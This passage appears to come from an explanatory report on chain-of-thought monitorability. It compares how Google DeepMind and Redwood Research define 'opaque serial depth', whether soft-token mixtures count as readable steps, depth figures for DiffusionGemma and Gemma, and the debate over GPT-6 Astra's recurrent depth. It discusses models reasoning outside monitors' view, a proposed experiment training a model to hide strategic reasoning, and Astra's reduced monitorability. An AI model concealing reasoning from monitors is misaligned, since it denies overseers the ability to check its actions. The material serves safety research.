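Engels and colleagues attribute their findings partly to DiffusionGemma's design, which keeps the vectors passed between rounds close to word embeddings, and partly to how Google DeepMind trained it. They warn that extensive training on outcomes alone could make such a model's internal states much harder to read. They also propose fine-tuning a copy of DiffusionGemma to reason strategically during the rounds and leave that reasoning out of its answer, then checking whether the short lists of words reveal it.

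## Whether a mixture counts as a readable step

Korbak and colleagues argued that long reasoning has to pass through written tokens, where a monitor can read it. For a model that feeds back mixtures, the argument works only if a mixture also counts as readable. In March 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a measure, opaque serial depth, that can be used to calculate how much this matters. It is the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through a readable state, so it is greater for such a model if mixtures don't count as readable.

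### The depth of one pass

Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat a model as a circuit, a diagram of simple operations such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The circuit's depth is the number of operations on its longest path from input to output. Operations that don't depend on each other can happen at the same time, so they add no depth. For example, adding up eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of three, because four additions can happen at once, then two, then one. Adding up n numbers has a depth of log₂ n, rounded up.

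Many different circuits can compute the same thing, and the definition uses the shallowest one of reasonable size. Nobody knows how to find that circuit for a large model, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the operations in a circuit they can write down, which gives an upper limit. This is the count for one pass through Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 62 layers.

| Part of the model | Depth |
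|---|---|
| Looking up the input token's embedding | 19 |
| 52 layers that attend to the last 1,024 tokens, at 185 each | 9,620 |
| 10 layers that attend to as many as 128,000 tokens, at 199 each | 1,990 |
| Final rescaling and output layer | 33 |
| Total | 11,662 |

Much of this depth comes from adding up long lists of numbers. For instance, a sum over the 5,376 numbers in a hidden state has a depth of 13. The length of the text matters much less, and doubling it adds only 20 to the total.

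The opaque serial depth of a whole run depends on which states count as readable, because a path ends when it reaches one. If the model writes 500 ordinary tokens, every path ends at the next token, and the depth stays at 11,662. The same is true of 500 soft tokens if they count as readable. If they don't, the longest path runs through all 500 passes:

500 × 11,662 ≈ 5.8 million

Building each mixture adds a few dozen operations, but this changes the total by less than 1%.

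The total is lower if some steps feed back an ordinary token, as Soft Thinking's filter does whenever the top token's probability reaches 95%. Suppose only 50 of the 500 steps feed back mixtures. The ordinary tokens in between don't break the path, because later positions can attend to hidden states that came from an earlier mixture. But only a mixture can take an unread result from the top layer back to the bottom, so the longest path goes through about 50 passes and has a depth of about 580,000.

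These figures are all limits on what a model could do. A mixture that is 99.9% one token adds as much depth as an even split, even though it passes on almost nothing besides the top token.

### Two tests for readability

The calculation can't determine which states are readable, so someone has to decide that beforehand. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two tests.

One way to test whether a state is readable is to ask people or AI monitors what the model did, such as whether a hint changed its answer. If they understand the state, they should be able to tell from it. In a tougher version, testers search for questions that the monitor can't answer. The test is fair only if the model can't do the task without the state. Otherwise, the monitor might fail only because the information was somewhere else.

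The other test is whether training shaped a state to imitate human writing or to look good to human readers. If it did, the state's contents probably mean what people take them to mean. This becomes less certain as developers add other incentives, such as rewards for correct answers.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider mixtures like Soft Thinking's readable under the training test, because they still consist of tokens and the model's training is unchanged. They roughly rank these mixtures below the written reasoning of current models and above Coconut's continuous thoughts. They accept that a long series of mixtures could in principle be much harder to use than text, because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. But they cite Wu and colleagues' finding that only a few paths matter in practice.

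If a model's training hasn't changed, we have good reason to think it hasn't invented a code. We have less reason to trust the percentages, since the model never saw a mixture in training. Neither reason applies once a developer rewards the model for reasoning in mixtures, as SofT-GRPO does.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose testing states with such added incentives by rewriting them in a way that keeps their meaning for human readers, then checking whether the model still performs as well. With a mixture, researchers could swap the weights of two near-synonyms, so that "so 90%, thus 10%" becomes "thus 90%, so 10%". A drop in accuracy would suggest that the weights have an effect readers can't see from the words. Accuracy can also drop simply because the input is unfamiliar, so earlier work on written reasoning trained the model briefly on both versions before comparing them.

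### Redwood's rule

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, uses a different rule, which excludes mixtures. It appears in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of which Redwood published on its blog in September 2026. A state counts as readable under this rule if it meets three conditions:

- The model originally learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand, such as text, code or images.
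- Nearly all its possible values got their meaning from that training. (Markers with an obvious meaning, such as "end of text", are also allowed.)
- Nobody has since changed the model so that it treats the state as a different kind of data.

A mixture does not count as a readable step because pretraining includes the separate tokens "Paris" and "Lyon", but never a blend of 67% "Paris" and 24% "Lyon". Sheffield and colleagues apply this to Soft Thinking and Mixture of Inputs, and multiply the depth of one pass by the number of steps. They also exclude methods such as Multiplex Thinking, which sample several tokens and average their embeddings. Each sampled token is an ordinary word, but their average is a kind of input that the model never received in pretraining.

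They would exclude a mixture even if it equaled the embedding of a real token. In the toy model, half Paris and half Lyon gives the same vector as Marseille. That vector means the next word is "Marseille" in ordinary text, but in a soft-token run it means the model gives Paris and Lyon equal weight, and pretraining did not teach the model to read it that way.

The rule treats all mixtures the same, however little they differ from a single token. The inputs in Mixture of Inputs are typically more than 99% one sampled token, yet 500 steps count as 500 opaque passes, the same as 500 steps of Coconut. This is a sensible precaution, since a model might learn to use the remaining 1%, but the count is little evidence of what a model does with the method today.

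Sheffield and colleagues also discuss limiting how much information can pass at each step, without restricting what that information means. A ten-token mixture carries at most about as much information as 13 ordinary tokens, so it might meet such a limit, whereas a raw hidden state would not. But a model could also meet the limit with invented tokens that mean nothing to humans.

### The objection to backpropagation

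Sheffield and colleagues also object to any state that training adjusts by backpropagation, the method Coconut's training uses to work back through a chain of steps. When a model writes ordinary text, backpropagation can't pass through the choice of a token, because the program picks one word or another and nothing in between. Reinforcement learning can then only favour some whole texts over others, and it starts from texts that resemble human writing.

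A vector has no such barrier, so backpropagation can shift each of its numbers in whatever direction helps the next step, and the result need not correspond to anything a person would recognise. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have a similar concern about diffusion models. They consider the intermediate states readable as long as the model is trained one round at a time, because training through several rounds at once would also shape those states to help later rounds.

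This objection doesn't apply to Soft Thinking, which involves no training, or to the noisy mixtures of Butt and colleagues, whose training rewards whole attempts. If backpropagation were the only reason to exclude a mixture, both kinds would probably count as readable. Sheffield and colleagues decided against using backpropagation as the only criterion, partly because developers might find other ways of updating a model that have the same effect.

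### Where the rulings differ

| What the model feeds back | Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Sheffield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Readable, but much more reward training could change this | Readable, even if training garbles it |
| Mixtures, in a model not trained on them | Readable | Opaque |
| Diffusion rounds that pass only tokens | Readable | Readable |
| Hidden states trained only to be useful | Probably opaque | Opaque |

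Redwood's rule is stricter about mixtures but more lenient about text. If reinforcement learning turned a model's written reasoning into nonsense, the rule would still count it as readable. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because they want developers to be able to apply the rule before training, when nobody knows how the text will turn out.

Whether a diffusion model counts as readable depends on what it passes between rounds. LLaDA and Dream normally pass only tokens and blanks, so they count as readable. If a developer added mixtures to them, as Kawamura and colleagues did, they would count as opaque. Sheffield and colleagues suspect that even token-only diffusion is harder to follow than left-to-right text, because so many words change at once, but their rule doesn't reflect this.

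### One model, two depths

DiffusionGemma passes mixtures as well as tokens, so Sheffield and colleagues classify it as opaque. Engels and colleagues used a program released by Brown-Cohen and colleagues to calculate its depth twice, once counting mixtures as readable steps and once not.

| | Depth | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, mixtures readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
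| DiffusionGemma, mixtures opaque | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The highest figure assumes the maximum of 48 rounds, 47 more than the figure for readable mixtures, so each round adds about 12,400 to the depth. At the usual 12 to 16 rounds, the depth would be about 8 to 10 times Gemma 4's.

The program also overstates Gemma 4's depth. Gemma 4 26B sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network, called experts, and its code sorts the tokens for efficiency. The program counts this sorting as depth, though Engels and colleagues note that it adds no real depth. This may partly explain why the program puts 48 rounds at only 28.6 times Gemma 4's depth.

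Engels and colleagues had to assume that the mixtures are readable to calculate the figure of 1.1, so the figure doesn't show that they are. Their evidence comes from the experiments in "DiffusionGemma: a released model that passes mixtures between steps", in which the model did as well with short lists of mostly familiar words. They acknowledge that the argument is "not airtight", since a list of familiar words could still hide reasoning that the words don't convey.

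Sheffield and colleagues think this kind of work is worthwhile but doubt that it can fully replace written reasoning. They also expect it to become less effective as models grow. They don't dispute the experiments. Their rule concerns the kind of state a design allows, whereas Engels and colleagues studied what one trained model did with that state. DiffusionGemma's design can therefore permit long unread computation even if, as far as anyone has measured, the model passes along little that a reader would miss.

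### What each approach is for

Redwood's rule is meant for developers choosing a design, who have no finished model to test and will have spent most of the money by the time they have one. The rule also helps outsiders compare companies, since the result depends only on the design, the training plan and how the company will run the model.

It doesn't need to be very precise for this purpose. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that the depth of standard models would grow by a factor of about 1.22 a year if training compute kept growing at its historical rate. Switching to 500 opaque mixtures would multiply depth by 500, which is equal to about 31 years of that growth.

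The measure is less reliable for small differences. In the DeepSeek-V4-Pro model, repeatedly rescaling 16 numbers at a time adds about 12,200 to the depth. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition, because such a small calculation couldn't hide any dangerous reasoning. Redwood and Google DeepMind also count operations differently. Gemma 3 1B has a depth of 1,954 by Redwood's count and 4,490 by Google DeepMind's, so ratios are more informative than totals.

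Tests on a finished model are more useful when a company is deciding whether to release it and what its monitors should see, but their results can go out of date. If Google DeepMind gave DiffusionGemma much more reward training, someone would have to repeat the word-list experiments, but the model's classification under Redwood's rule would stay the same.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, advises companies to prefer, all else equal, designs that need a chain of thought for long reasoning until interpretability methods can provide similar insight. By that standard, results like DiffusionGemma's could eventually justify an exception, though one small model is weak evidence for a general exception.

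### The dispute over Astra

The question of depth became public in September 2026, when The Information, a technology publication, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used a different technique, recurrent depth, which is the looping mentioned in the first section. Raschka, who writes about language model design, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model that applies its 22 layers twice for the depth of a 44-layer model.

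Looping multiplies the depth of a pass by the number of loops, but the path still ends at the next written token. With opaque mixtures, the path continues for as long as the model reasons. A model with two loops that writes 500 tokens has about twice the usual depth, while one that feeds back 500 opaque mixtures has 500 times the usual depth.

The report still alarmed many researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of Redwood's paper, said that if the report was true, it might describe the worst development for AI safety so far (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Others worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself, because they expected competitors to copy the technique and take it further, according to a *Fortune* article on Astra's design (Kahn, 2026).

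Pachocki replied that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Kahn reports that Pachocki and colleagues said OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible. Raschka thinks Astra probably uses looping, but notes that OpenAI hasn't officially confirmed it and that Pachocki's statement would also be true of a model with twice as many ordinary layers.

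Arike (2026), in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, finds the reply reassuring about Astra but less so about its successors. Greenblatt pointed out that OpenAI might have set the number of loops low and might easily be able to raise it. Research models have run with as many as 64 loops. But Arike notes that the largest published looped model uses only two, which may mean that more loops don't help enough to justify the extra computation.

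Even a twofold increase in depth could matter. Experts on circuit depth told Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, that a limit on depth gives real protection only if it is very low. Arike also cites an estimate, based on open models, that 1.3 times as many layers doubles the length of task a model can do without written reasoning. At that rate, doubling the layers would make that length about six times as great. The AI Security Institute's results for Astra show a similar jump, from about six minutes to 40. The match may be a coincidence, because the estimate is uncertain, repeating layers probably helps less than adding new ones, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much deeper Astra is than its predecessor.

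OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because its reasoning is shorter and often leaves out the evidence a monitor needs. Astra is also much better at shaping its reasoning on request, for example by alternating capital and small letters. When its reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, it followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning a task required inside unrelated text.

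People disagree about whether greater depth caused the decline. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain Astra's greater control over its written reasoning, but this doesn't rule them out as a cause of the overall decline. Raschka suspects that greater capability alone explains why Astra writes less. Sheffield and colleagues think greater depth may have contributed significantly, and find it plausible that Astra is two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous models. The public evidence doesn't settle the question, because a better-trained model of the same depth could also do more without writing.

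### What companies have disclosed

No developer of a leading commercial model appears to have said that it uses soft tokens. The clearest disclosed case from a major laboratory is DiffusionGemma, an open model much weaker than the best commercial ones. The other developers' silence is only weak evidence that they don't use soft tokens, because companies rarely publish their designs, and Sheffield and colleagues say they don't know the depths of closed models.

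Pachocki didn't say which states he counted as readable, so his statement doesn't fully answer the question for OpenAI either. If a model fed back hundreds of mixtures, its depth would be far more than twice GPT-4's if OpenAI counted them as opaque, but they would hardly change the figure if OpenAI counted them as readable. Nothing suggests that Astra uses mixtures, but a company whose model did could truthfully report a low depth by counting them as readable.

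Redwood Research wants AI companies to report regularly how much unwritten reasoning their designs allow, with outside verification. For a soft-token model, a useful report would give the depth of that reasoning both with and without counting mixtures as readable steps, as Engels and colleagues did for DiffusionGemma. It would also give the evidence for treating the mixtures as readable.
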